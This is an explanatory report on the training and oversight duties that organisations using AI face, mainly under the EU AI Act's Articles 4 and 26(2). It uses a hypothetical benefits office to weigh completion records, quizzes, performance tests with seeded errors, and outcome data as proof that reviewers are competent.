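# AI literacy and oversight-training duties for organisations that use AI systems

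## What training duties ask for and what could prove them met

A growing number of laws and government rules require organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to train the people who operate those systems or check their results. The broadest training duty is in the European Union's AI Act. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, calls it the first binding one to cover a whole economy and dates its start to February 2025. Canada's federal government and parts of the United States government have rules for their own agencies, and data protection law is also relevant wherever a person must be able to intervene in an automated decision. An organisation can meet some of these rules by running a suitable course, but others require that the people who took the course can do the work.

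The AI Act's terms are useful beyond Europe. Article 3, in the European Commission's edition, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A company that sells software for screening job applications is a provider, and the employer who buys it is a deployer. The provider supplies "instructions for use" explaining the system's purpose and proper use. Because the deployer's staff did not build the system, their training will often have to start from these instructions. The same article defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The Act's strictest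 duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are those in listed categories such as recruitment and public benefits.

For those systems, the Act relies heavily on human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can disregard, correct or stop it. The reviewer is the person who checks the system's outputs, before or after they take effect. Oversight appeals to legislators because someone with the power to overrule the system can protect citizens from its mistakes. But this works only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. People tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, including wrong ones, which psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who accepts every output delays decisions without correcting any, yet the organisation can still show that a person approved each one.

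Legislators usually turn to training, reasoning that a reviewer who knows what the system does and where it tends to fail should be better placed to disagree with it. But a person can know about automation bias and still give in to it, and only experiments can settle how far teaching helps. Legislators have also had wider aims than catching errors. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, justifies AI literacy as a way to equip people to make informed decisions about deploying AI.

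In a hypothetical case, a public benefits office with 40 caseworkers buys an AI system from a software company, which makes the office the deployer and the company the provider. The system reads each application and recommends granting or refusing it, with a short reason. A caseworker sees the recommendation before any decision takes effect and can accept it, change it or pass the file to a supervisor. Each caseworker handles 50 recommendations a week. Five of the 50 are wrong, but nobody in the office knows which five. All 40 caseworkers have taken a two-hour online course on the system that ends with a ten-question quiz, and the office keeps a spreadsheet of names, dates and scores.

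### Four kinds of proof

This office could in principle offer an inspector or a court four kinds of evidence about its training. It already has the material for the first two rows of the table.

| Kind of proof | What the office would hold | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Names, dates, course content | Who took which course, and when | Whether anyone learned anything |
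| Learning | Quiz scores, ideally from before and after the course | Whether caseworkers know more about the system and its faults | Whether they use that knowledge on a real file |
| Performance | Results of a realistic test that includes known wrong outputs | Whether a caseworker catches wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone | Whether the same happens under an ordinary workload, and whether the course is the reason |
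| Outcome | Figures on live decisions, with a comparison | Whether decisions are better because caseworkers had the training | Which part of the training helped, and for how long |

The scheme adapts an older one from workplace training. Donald Kirkpatrick wrote his doctoral dissertation in the 1950s on the effect of supervisory training for industrial foremen. He adapted the work of Raymond Katzell, according to *Building a Culture of Evaluation*, a book from ATD, the trade association for training professionals. He published his ideas in four journal articles beginning in November 1959 (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2009, *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels™*), and summarized them as reaction, learning, behavior and results.

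His successors still define them in much the same way. In Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2022), *An Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick® Model*, reaction is how far participants find the training favourable, engaging and relevant to their jobs. Learning is how far they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment. Behavior is how far they apply what they learned once they are back at work, and results are the targeted outcomes that occur because of the training and its later reinforcement. (Both authors sell training and consulting built on the model, so their definitions are a better guide than their claims for its success.)

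Kirkpatrick's scheme only loosely matches the four kinds of proof. It has no level for completion, because it starts with what participants thought of a course and takes their attendance for granted. Regulators and auditors often start with attendance, and participants' opinions have little value as legal evidence. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003), a statistical synthesis of 162 sources on workplace training, found very little reason to believe that liking a course indicates how much a person learned or how their work changed. Yet in a 2002 industry survey cited in the synthesis, 78% of organisations measured participants' reactions, while 32% measured learning and 7% measured results.

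Proof of performance can also fall under two of Kirkpatrick's levels, learning and behavior. Arthur and colleagues count performance tests among the measures of learning and reserve "behavior" for actual work on the job. By their definitions, a test on prepared files would measure learning if it were held in a training room, but it would come much closer to measuring behavior if the files were added unannounced to a caseworker's ordinary queue.

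A completion record is weak evidence, but an organisation can hardly do without one. If the record includes the course content, an inspector can see whether the course covered the system the office uses, an earlier version, or AI in general. The record cannot show that the caseworker paid attention. Interface makes the same distinction, saying that completion records could show that a measure occurred, while assessments could give evidence about whether understanding improved.

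Quiz scores are stronger evidence, but a single score after the course shows only what a person knew that day. To show improvement, the office also needs a score from before the course. The quality of the test matters too. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that the validated ones were for students and the general population and that few had been through more than basic validity checks. An office that writes its own ten questions has no particular reason to think they distinguish good reviewers from bad ones.

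Studies have also measured a gap between what people learn in training and what they later do. Arthur and colleagues expressed the effects of training in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 puts the average trained person half a standard deviation above the average person in the comparison group. In the 17 comparisons that measured both learning and behavior after the same training, the effect was 0.66 on learning and 0.44 on behavior, a drop of a third. Across all the studies they reviewed, the effect was between 0.60 and 0.63 whichever measure was used, but those averages compare different courses with one another. The 17 comparisons are therefore more relevant, although they cover only 839 people and the effects varied widely. The gap is a good reason not to treat a quiz score as a measure of performance, but the studies date from 1960 to 2000 and concern workplace training in general,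 so they provide no estimate for people who review AI outputs.

A performance test has to record both how many wrong outputs a caseworker catches and how many right ones they leave alone. In the benefits office, a caseworker who accepts all 50 recommendations makes the right decision 45 times, a score of 90%, but catches no errors. One who reverses all 50 catches every error but also overturns 45 sound recommendations. Neither is a useful reviewer, yet either could score well on a test that used only one measure. The practical way to record both is with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among a reviewer's cases. But people who know they are being tested may look harder than they would at the end of a busy week, and invented errors may be easier to spot than the system's real ones.

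Legislators would presumably most like to have proof of outcome, but it is the hardest kind to get. Only 26 of the 397 effects in the synthesis by Arthur and colleagues concerned results. Researchers measured those results an average of 159 days after the training, compared with 26 days for learning, and by then other causes have had time to act. If the benefits office loses fewer appeals next year, the reason may be the course, a software update, a change in the eligibility rules, or a fall in the number of claimants who appeal.

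For a training duty, evidence of completion cannot stand in for evidence of learning, nor learning for performance, nor performance for better decisions. An office with 40 certificates and 40 good quiz scores still has to find out whether its caseworkers catch errors. Kirkpatrick's four-level model has drawn much criticism on this point. *Analysing synthesis of evidence in a systematic review in health professions education* reports objections both to reading the levels as a causal sequence and to ranking them by value. Kirkpatrick originally wrote of "steps", according to *Sharpening the lens to evaluate interprofessional education and interprofessional collaboration*, but the version his successors published in 2023 contains an explicit causal model, of a kind that critics had shown to be highly problematic almost three decades earlier.

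### Whether the training happened, whether it worked, and whether the reviewer is competent

"Our staff are trained" can mean that the training took place, that the reviewer is competent, or that the training made the reviewer competent. Organisations and regulators often treat these claims as one, but evidence for one can be useless for another.

The way to establish whether a person is competent is to test them, regardless of how they became competent. A caseworker with 20 years in the job may catch four out of five deliberately planted errors without having attended any course, while a colleague with a training certificate may catch only one. How well the caseworker catches errors is what matters to the claimant whose file they handle.

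The effect of training is the difference between how people perform after it and how they would have performed without it, so testing trained people is not enough to measure it. Suppose the 40 caseworkers catch six in ten seeded errors after the course. If they also caught six in ten before it, the course added nothing to their performance, however competent they are. If they instead went from two in ten to four in ten, the course may have doubled their success rate, though they still miss most of the errors. Even a before-and-after comparison is unreliable, because people improve with practice on the system and on the test itself. Arthur and colleagues excluded from their synthesis every study that only tested a single group before and after training. The office would learn more if it randomly chose 20 caseworkers to take the course this month, sent the other 20 next month, and tested all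 40 in between.

A poor result can also have more than one cause. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick warn that organisations often mistake weak performance for a lack of knowledge and retrain people when the problem is motivation or working conditions. A caseworker who has three minutes for each file may know exactly where the system fails but have no time to check for errors. More training would improve the office's completion record without helping claimants.

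### Duties to take measures and duties of result

How much of this an organisation has to prove depends on the type of duty. The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international commercial contracts that UNILEX reproduces in its *Selected Bibliography by Article*, distinguish a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. A duty of best efforts requires the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. Civil-law countries speak of an "obligation of means", which OHADAC, a project to harmonise business law in the Caribbean, equates with the common law's best efforts.

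An organisation meets a duty to take training measures by making an appropriate effort, even if some of its staff learn little. If the duty is one of result, the organisation breaches it when the stated result is missing, however good the course was. That result may be only that the reviewer is competent, and competent reviewers still make some wrong decisions.

The Principles also list factors for deciding which type of duty a contract contains. In UNILEX's text, these include how the contract expresses the obligation, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. Statutes are not contracts, but the analogy helps to explain why training duties come in both types. A duty to train fits an effort standard because much depends on the employee, and no employer can make every employee learn. It is fairer to hold an employer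 to a result when it chooses reviewers, because it can test its staff and keep those who fail away from the task.

Wording is usually the best clue:

- "Take measures" points to effort. The organisation has to show what it did and why that was suitable for these people and this system.
- "Ensure" points to a result, unless other words soften it. In its original form the AI Act's literacy duty combined "ensure" with "to their best extent", which pulled in both directions.
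- "Necessary competence", the Act's phrase for people who oversee high-risk systems, describes the reviewer and not the course. A certificate is some evidence of competence, but the phrase itself calls for an ability.

European Union legislators deliberately replaced the obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy with an obligation to take measures in support of it. The preamble to the amending regulation describes the original obligation as stringent, unsuitable for some types of organisation, and a burden on smaller enterprises in particular. *EU AI Act* (2026), a short note from the publicly funded German learning platform AI Campus, likewise interprets the change to mean that organisations need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

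Some rules don't fit neatly into either type. According to OPM, the federal government's personnel office, United States federal agencies must evaluate their training programmes every year to determine how well they contribute to the agency's mission and performance goals. The rule covers all training, whether or not it involves AI. It requires agencies to assess outcomes but doesn't specify what outcome the training must achieve, so an agency that evaluated honestly and found a weak effect would still have done the required evaluation.

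How much the benefits office's spreadsheet proves depends on the type of duty. If the duty is to take measures, the names, dates and course content are most of the evidence needed, and the office would mainly have to add why it thought a two-hour course suited caseworkers who decide on people's income. If the rule is that reviewers must have the necessary competence, the spreadsheet doesn't show whether any of the 40 reviewers has it.

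## The EU duty to support staff AI literacy

Article 4 has the widest reach of the AI Act's training duties. It binds every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of the system, so it applies to the benefits office with its 40 caseworkers and to a small firm whose staff write advertisements with a chatbot. According to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the article, it also applies to organisations outside the European Union if the system is on the Union market, if someone uses it in the Union, or if its use affects people there. The number of organisations covered is growing quickly. Interface cites Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

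Article 3(56) defines AI literacy more broadly and vaguely than the ability to review an output. *AI literacy*, a guidance page from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), reproduces the definition in full. The definition covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that providers and deployers need for informed use. It also covers those of "affected persons", such as the office's claimants, although Article 4 does not require anyone to train them.

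The definition doesn't mention spotting errors. A general course on what AI is and where it tends to go wrong fits the definition at least as well as training in how to spot errors does, although a caseworker who can't tell a bad recommendation from a good one arguably lacks the "skills" for informed use.

### The two versions of Article 4

The duty began to apply on 2 February 2025. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) quotes its original wording. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's amending regulation replaced that wording with a version that keeps much of the original sentence.

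| Element | Original text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | The same |
| What they must do | "take measures" | The same |
| Aim of the measures | "to ensure" AI literacy | "to support the development of" AI literacy |
| Effort | "to their best extent" | No phrase on effort |
| Level | "a sufficient level" | No level, and no duty to guarantee one for any individual |
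| Whose literacy | Staff, and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | The same |
| What the organisation must take into account | These people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom it will use the system | The same |
| Role of public bodies | None in Article 4 | Support from the Commission and Member States, practical examples from the Commission, recommendations from the European Artificial Intelligence Board |

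The original Article 4 was never a pure duty of result, because it required organisations to "take measures". The Commission referred to the article's "best effort provisions" in its questions and answers. Still, an authority could test whether staff had reached "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, even if the organisation had run a conscientious programme. Neither the legislators nor the Commission ever defined that level. Under the current text, the question of whether staff have reached it no longer arises.

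The removal of "to their best extent" is harder to interpret. The phrase softened "ensure", but it could also mean that each organisation had to do as much as it could, which would require a lot from a large bank. The current text does not specify how hard an organisation must try. An authority that considers a programme inadequate must therefore base its argument on another part of the sentence, most obviously the list of things the organisation must take into account.

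Under the new closing sentence of Article 4(1), organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". One caseworker failing the quiz therefore does not by itself establish a breach. The sentence covers only individual results, so an organisation could still face a complaint about the measure itself if none of the 40 caseworkers learned anything from the course.

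### How the duty nearly disappeared

The European Commission originally proposed removing the literacy duty from providers and deployers. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, the Commission and the Member States would instead "encourage" these organisations to take literacy measures. The law firm William Fry concluded in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) that AI literacy "would no longer be a legal obligation".

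Commission officials explained the reasoning to Member States at a meeting on 9 January 2026. Their main objection, set out in the slides for the meeting (European Commission, *AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2026), was that the duty was vaguely worded yet binding and enforceable by administrative fines. The Commission did not think adding detail would fix the vagueness, because its work on implementation had shown that suitable measures vary strongly with an organisation's size, its sector and the risks of its systems, and that literacy serves different purposes for different people along the supply chain.

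The slides also consider two alternatives to the Commission's proposal. In the Commission's view, deleting Article 4 would have diminished the role of literacy in the Act, and keeping the article but ruling out sanctions would probably have undermined its objective. But the proposal relies on encouragement, which involves neither a duty nor a sanction, and it is hard to see why that would serve the objective better than a duty without sanctions.

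The Commission answered that existing programmes would carry on because encouragement would continue and because Article 26(2), the separate rule on people who oversee high-risk systems, "continues to apply". But Article 26(2) did not yet apply in January 2026, and the same reform has since postponed it to December 2027 for systems such as those used in recruitment and public benefits. If the proposal had passed unchanged on the same timetable, the benefits office would have had no training duty under the Act for about 16 months, from late July 2026 to the start of December 2027.

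In a press release of 21 January 2026 on their joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommended keeping a duty on providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy among their staff. They said any new duty on public authorities should "complement, not replace" the responsibilities of the organisations that develop and use the systems. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions.

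Much of the disagreement is about who can provide useful training. A ministry can publish a good free course on AI in general, but it can't know that a benefits office's system tends to misread irregular earnings, or that half the caseworkers there joined last month. The Commission's strongest point is that suitable measures differ so much between organisations. That is a good reason not to write one detailed standard for everybody, and also to leave the choice of measures with the organisations, as the data protection bodies wanted.

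The Commission had a better case on the burden for small firms. Under the original text, a business with five employees and one chatbot had to work out what "a sufficient level" meant and could be fined if it guessed wrong. A large company can pay a lawyer to answer that question and spread the cost over thousands of staff. The final preamble refers to data on this burden but gives no figures, so the size of the burden remains unclear.

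The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament took different positions in their drafts of the preamble, which appear side by side in the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating table dated 8 May 2026. The Council accepted the Commission's idea of encouraging AI literacy. It added that the Board, a body of Member State representatives, should adopt recommendations with common objectives, and that the encouragement would complement other duties to ensure adequate training, such as the one in Article 26(2). Parliament's draft still referred to an "obligation on providers and deployers". It asked the Commission for guidance on how to meet it in practice and singled out small and medium-sized enterprises for help.

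In the compromise, Parliament kept a binding duty on organisations, though a weaker one than the data protection bodies had requested. The Council's proposal for Board recommendations became Article 4(3). The Commission's plan for public authorities to promote literacy became Article 4(2), which adds to the organisations' duty rather than replacing it. Small firms are not exempt, but Article 4(2) names them as the main beneficiaries of public support.

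The reasons in recital 8 of the final regulation reflect this bargain. The Commission had claimed in its draft that a horizontal duty, one that applies across all sectors, was ineffective. The legislators dropped that claim from the final recital and objected only to "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy". They also wrote that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". This is an odd reason for amending a duty that remains binding, and it is probably left over from the draft, which would have removed the duty. The recital also omits the Council's reminder about Article 26(2). The omission has no legal effect on that article, but someone who reads only Article 4 and its recital could easily conclude that the Act no longer requires anyone to be competent.

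### What the official guidance asks for

The European Commission published its first questions and answers on Article 4 on 7 May 2025, according to the National Law Review. They concern the original wording but cover practical questions in more detail than the article does. The Commission said that Article 4 "does not entail an obligation to measure the knowledge of AI of employees", then repeated that organisations should ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. An employer could hardly know that the level was sufficient without measuring something. The amendment has removed this difficulty by dropping the reference to a sufficient level.

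The Commission was equally relaxed about documentation. Organisations need no certificate and can keep "an internal record of trainings and/or other guiding initiatives". Even under the stricter text, then, the Commission accepted proof of completion, and the record did not have to be of formal training.

The Commission was firmer about instructions for use. It said that in many cases, simply relying on them or asking staff to read them "might be ineffective and insufficient", and it called for further measures for high-risk systems. If the benefits office had emailed the software company's manual to all 40 caseworkers and logged that each of them opened it, it would have fully documented a measure that the Commission considered inadequate. An organisation can use an internal record as evidence that it took a measure, but the measure must still suit the staff and the system.

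In the rest of the answers, the effort required mostly depends on the system and the person. Employees who use ChatGPT to translate or to write advertising text should be told about its specific risks, such as hallucination, where it produces plausible but false statements. People who review a system's outputs need skills specific to that system. Someone with a degree in AI development will normally count as literate without further steps, but the organisation should still ask whether that person knows the organisation's systems and the legal and ethical issues. A contractor needs the same skills as an employee doing the same task.

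The Commission expected organisations, at a minimum, to ensure their people had a general understanding of AI, and to consider whether they were providers or deployers and what risks their systems posed. They were then to base their literacy measures on that analysis, allowing for differences in what people already knew. The AI Office, the Commission department that works on the Act's implementation, said it would not impose strict requirements or mandatory training. Asked whether it would share a rubric for testing compliance, it promised more examples and updated answers but did not offer a rubric.

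According to the reference list in Interface's brief, an updated edition of the questions and answers appeared on 27 July 2026, the day the new Article 4 took effect. Interface says the Commission's current resources cover a range of possible measures, including training, guidance and awareness initiatives. The 2025 answers are still available on other websites. Those on certificates, internal records and measuring knowledge are consistent with the new wording, but the repeated statements that organisations should ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy are not. An organisation that copies those statements into a policy is committing to more than Article 4 now requires.

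The Commission also keeps a repository of more than 40 literacy practices, gathered in two surveys. The first ran between December 2024 and February 2025 and went to organisations that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme. The second ran between April and June 2025 and was open to any organisation. Copying a practice from the repository does not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission checks only that contributions meet minimum criteria of transparency and reliability, and publication does not mean it has endorsed or evaluated them. The examples can give the benefits office ideas about format and audience, but a listing is not evidence that anyone learned from the programme.

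Article 4(2) now obliges the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance on the Act's single information platform. The platform also offers a compliance checker and a form for sending questions to a team of experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*. The examples could carry more weight than the repository, since their stated purpose is to illustrate compliance. Article 4(3) requires the Board to adopt recommendations, but these are addressed to the Commission and the Member States, not to employers.

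Guidance written since the amendment shows little sign of either. The Bundesnetzagentur quotes both paragraphs in full, but the help it lists is older material, such as the repository, a webinar and the questions and answers. A month after the amendment, Interface was still calling on policymakers to develop practical examples and tools for evaluation.

### National guidance

Germany's guidance, issued by the Bundesnetzagentur, is the most useful of the national texts because it deals with the new wording. The agency says Article 4 does not require standardised training, external certification or an AI officer. Organisations can choose the format and content of their measures, but their decisions "should be plausible and understandable".

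The agency recommends a cycle of three steps. First, the organisation works out who develops, operates or uses which AI systems, for what purpose and with what risks. Second, it designs measures that fit those findings and sets goals and responsibilities for them. Third, it documents the measures, evaluates them regularly and updates them. The records should cover each measure's type, content, duration and participants. The evaluation might assess "whether objectives have been met" and whether anything needs adjusting.

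This German advice on evaluation goes beyond Article 4, and the agency presents the whole cycle as a guideline. The agency also lets each organisation choose the objectives it evaluates against, so an organisation that follows the advice in good faith can end up with stronger or weaker evidence depending on how ambitious its goals were. If the benefits office aims for all caseworkers to finish the course by March, it can evaluate the measure with the spreadsheet it already has. If it wants caseworkers to be able to name the three situations in which the system most often fails, it needs at least a quiz. Only an objective about catching wrong recommendations would lead it to use a performance test.

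The agency also suggests teaching the content in stages, starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the organisation's own systems and their legal classification, and then training people for particular roles. The later stages would matter most to the office's claimants, because a programme that covered only the basics would teach caseworkers what machine learning is but nothing about the recommendations on their screens.

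*Article 4*, from Spain's AI supervisory agency AESIA, reproduces the Commission's 2025 answers almost word for word, including those on measuring knowledge and on internal records. This spares companies working in several countries a separate Spanish standard. The disadvantage is that the page keeps the original wording, including the duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and offers less help than the German guidance on how to choose or evaluate a measure.

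The Dutch data protection authority published *Getting started with AI literacy* in March 2025, about two months before the Commission's answers, according to SAIG's *News & updates* (2026), a legal timeline in Dutch and English. Like the Spanish page, this guidance dates from the time of the original duty. The timeline describes that duty as one to ensure "demonstrable" AI literacy, but Article 4 did not use that word, and the Commission had expressly said that employers need not measure knowledge. Readers of secondary summaries may therefore have believed that they had to provide more proof than the law required, which would have added to the burden that the amendment was supposed to relieve.

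### Who enforces Article 4

Member States enforce Article 4 through market surveillance authorities, which they must designate to check whether AI systems and the organisations behind them comply with the Act. The AI Office does not enforce Article 4, but it works with the Board towards a consistent approach. According to the European Commission's 2025 answers, the national authorities would start supervising and enforcing on 2 August 2026.

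The original Article 4 was binding from February 2025, but legislators replaced it with new wording that took effect six days before authorities were due to gain the power to enforce it. Enforcement practice under the phrase "a sufficient level" is therefore unlikely to develop, and practice under the new wording has had barely two months to do so. The Commission gave no direct answer when asked in 2025 whether authorities could later impose penalties for failures going back to February of that year.

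Article 99 of the 2024 Act sets maximum fines for breaches of certain listed provisions, but Article 4 is not among them. Member States can still set penalties for breaching Article 4 under national law, and the Commission treated administrative fines as available in its slides of January 2026. The size of any penalty may therefore differ from one country to another.

Any sanction has to be proportionate. The Commission listed the nature and gravity of the infringement as relevant, along with whether the organisation acted intentionally or negligently. It added that authorities might be readier to impose a sanction where poor training or guidance had demonstrably led to an incident. Bundesnetzagentur makes a similar connection from the German side: a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results. (An injured person's claim for damages is a separate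 matter under national law, and the Act itself creates no right to compensation.)

German organisations also need not expect regular advance checks of their literacy measures. If other countries follow the same course, most organisations will have to explain their training to an authority only if something goes wrong. The authority will then probably ask specific questions, such as what a caseworker had learned about a system before accepting its wrong recommendation. General evidence about the training programme may not answer them.

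### Whether a training log is enough

A training log is evidence of compliance with Article 4, but it may not be complete proof. As amended, the article requires organisations to take measures, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level of AI literacy, and a log shows that the measures took place. The Commission accepted internal records even when the duty was stricter, and it said that nobody had to measure knowledge. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends good records so that organisations can prove "at any time" that they comply.

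Article 4 does not require proof of learning or performance, so an organisation can comply without a single test score. But its measures must take account of the staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and of the context of use. It must also consider the people on whom it will use the system. The legislators kept these requirements when they removed the required level of AI literacy. A list of names, dates and course titles can't show that anyone considered whether the training suited the staff and the system.

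The two main commentaries published since the amendment interpret the duty similarly. Interface reads the new text as requiring organisations to determine which measures are appropriate and to "establish a reasoned basis for those choices", and Bundesnetzagentur refers to plausible and understandable decisions. Neither commentary binds a court, and Interface has some interest in a reading that makes frameworks for choosing and documenting training necessary, because it proposes one. Even so, it is hard to see what "taking into account" would mean if an organisation could choose its training at random.

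An organisation must have reasons for its choice of training, but Article 4 does not require it to keep documents, and the official advice on records is not binding. A small firm could in principle explain its choice orally when an authority asks. But the authority is likely to ask after an incident, perhaps two years after the course was chosen, when the person who chose it has left. A note written at the time is much better evidence than a later reconstruction, and an authority may well suspect that reasons given only after the harm were not the real ones.

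For the benefits office, such a note might fill one page. The office would identify the system, describe what the caseworkers do with its recommendations, and state roughly how experienced they are. It would list the possible failures described in the software company's instructions and record that a wrong refusal can leave a household without income. It would then explain why a two-hour online course was a reasonable response. If all 40 caseworkers took the same course, although some had used the system for years and others had never seen it, the office should also explain why.

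Writing it could also reveal gaps in the log. The spreadsheet lists 40 caseworkers, but Article 4 also covers people who use the system on the office's behalf without being its employees. An agency worker who fills in for someone on leave, and accepts or changes recommendations for three weeks, would be missing from the log even if it were complete for staff.

An organisation is more likely to fall short on the content of the course. Suppose the instructions for use include a warning that the system often misjudges applicants with irregular earnings, but the course never mentions it. A caseworker then accepts several wrong refusals for seasonal workers. The office can prove that the caseworker attended, and it had no duty to guarantee what the caseworker knew. But it would struggle to show that it had taken the context of use into account, because the most relevant fact about that context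 was in a document it already had.

How far the organisation must react to bad results is less certain. Article 4 does not require the office to hold its ten-question quiz. If the office does hold it and 35 of the 40 caseworkers fail, the closing sentence of Article 4(1) means that the office did not have to guarantee a pass. But that sentence probably would not protect the office if it ran the same course unchanged the following year, since it would then know that the course was doing little to "support the development" of anyone's literacy. Perversely, an office that never tests its staff will never hold such evidence. Bundesnetzagentur's advice to evaluate measures regularly encourages testing, but so far it is a recommendation from one national agency.

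## The EU duty to assign oversight of high-risk AI to trained people

Article 26(2) of the AI Act applies to far fewer organisations than the literacy duty in Article 4, but it requires more of them. It covers only deployers of high-risk systems, such as the benefits office, and only the people they assign to human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, these must be natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and "the necessary support". The paragraph does not mention courses, certificates, tests or records.

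### The wording of Article 26(2)

The duty to "assign" oversight is about choosing people. The office can meet it by training its current caseworkers, hiring others, or giving the task to those who already do it well. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and the office does not have to make all 40 caseworkers reviewers. It could pick the ten best, as long as ten people could properly check the 2,000 recommendations that arrive each week. But this freedom is for carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. If the software company's instructions require a person to check every refusal before it takes effect, anyone who makes that check is doing oversight, whatever their job title.

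Oversight must be assigned to "natural persons", so an organisation cannot give it to another AI system. An outside company can supply the staff, but each person must have the qualities the article lists.

The "necessary" level of those qualities depends on the task, and the Act does not quantify it. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that deployers should work out what is necessary from Article 14, which describes what people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do.

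"Competence" is the ability to do the job. A caseworker is competent if they can tell sound recommendations from bad ones reliably enough to make the check worthwhile. "Training" is less clear, since it could mean professional education or instruction on this particular system. Article 14 refers to the system's own capacities and limitations, so a general qualification in benefits law is unlikely to be enough.

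"Authority" is the power to depart from the system's recommendation. The office's caseworkers formally have this authority because they can change a recommendation. They would have much less of it in practice if they could accept a recommendation with one click but needed a written justification and a supervisor's signature to change it. "Support" is the only item that people cannot bring to the job themselves, so the deployer has to provide time, access to the claimant's documents and someone to ask.

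### Whether training is enough to show competence

The text gives deployers little basis for treating a completed course as competence, because it lists competence and training separately and joins them with "and". Lawyers normally assume that every word in a statute has a purpose. One of these two words would be unnecessary if training always produced competence, or if competence alone were enough.

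On a strict reading, the office therefore cannot assign a certificate holder who misses most wrong recommendations, or an experienced caseworker who catches most of them but has had no instruction on the system. Instruction is useful even to the experienced caseworker, because experience prepares people only for errors they have already seen, and a software update can introduce new ones.

The neighbouring provisions support the same reading. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, and Article 4 also refers to taking measures, but Article 26(2) has no such phrase. Recital 91 of the 2024 Act states that deployers should ensure that the people they assign have the necessary competence, including an adequate level of AI literacy.

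The Act doesn't define competence, set a pass mark or appoint anyone to certify reviewers. An authority that finds a suitable course, a full attendance record and no sign of problems will probably infer that the reviewers are competent. In that case their training is evidence of their competence, though other evidence can outweigh it.

The best reading is that competence is a result the deployer must secure, though a fairly modest one. The person assigned must be able to do the job throughout the assignment. One wrongly accepted refusal does not put the office in breach. But if all 40 caseworkers scored nine out of ten on the quiz and then let nearly every wrong refusal through, the office would have assigned oversight to people without the necessary competence, even if it had chosen the course with great care. That care would probably have been enough to satisfy Article 4.

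### What the provider has to supply

A reviewer's competence depends partly on the system's provider, which the deployer does not control. Article 13, in the version on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with complete and correct instructions for use.

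The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the benefits office, a built-in measure might be an on-screen warning whenever an applicant has irregular earnings. A measure for the deployer might be a rule that a caseworker reads the full application before confirming a refusal.

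Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies the list to the benefits office.

| Point of Article 14(4) | What the provider must enable reviewers to do | What a caseworker would also need from the office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Instruction on the errors this system is known to make |
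| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Teaching about the bias, and a workload that leaves time to think |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Practice in checking the system's short reasons against the file |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Permission to do so without penalty or delay |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | A known procedure, and a manager who will back its use |

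Training can help with the first three rows, but the last two depend mainly on authority, the software and how the office works. Even excellent training would therefore leave part of Article 26(2) unmet.

The provider must make oversight possible, and the deployer must assign someone who can do it. If the system gives reasons too vague to check, even a very competent caseworker will struggle, and the provider has probably breached Article 14. If the reasons are clear but the caseworkers never read them, the office is more likely to be at fault.

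The two sets of duties also start on the same day. Until then, an office that wants useful information about a system's weaknesses has to get it through its contract with the provider.

### Two reviewers for biometric identification

The Act also sets a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the "necessary competence, training and authority", the same phrase as in Article 26(2).

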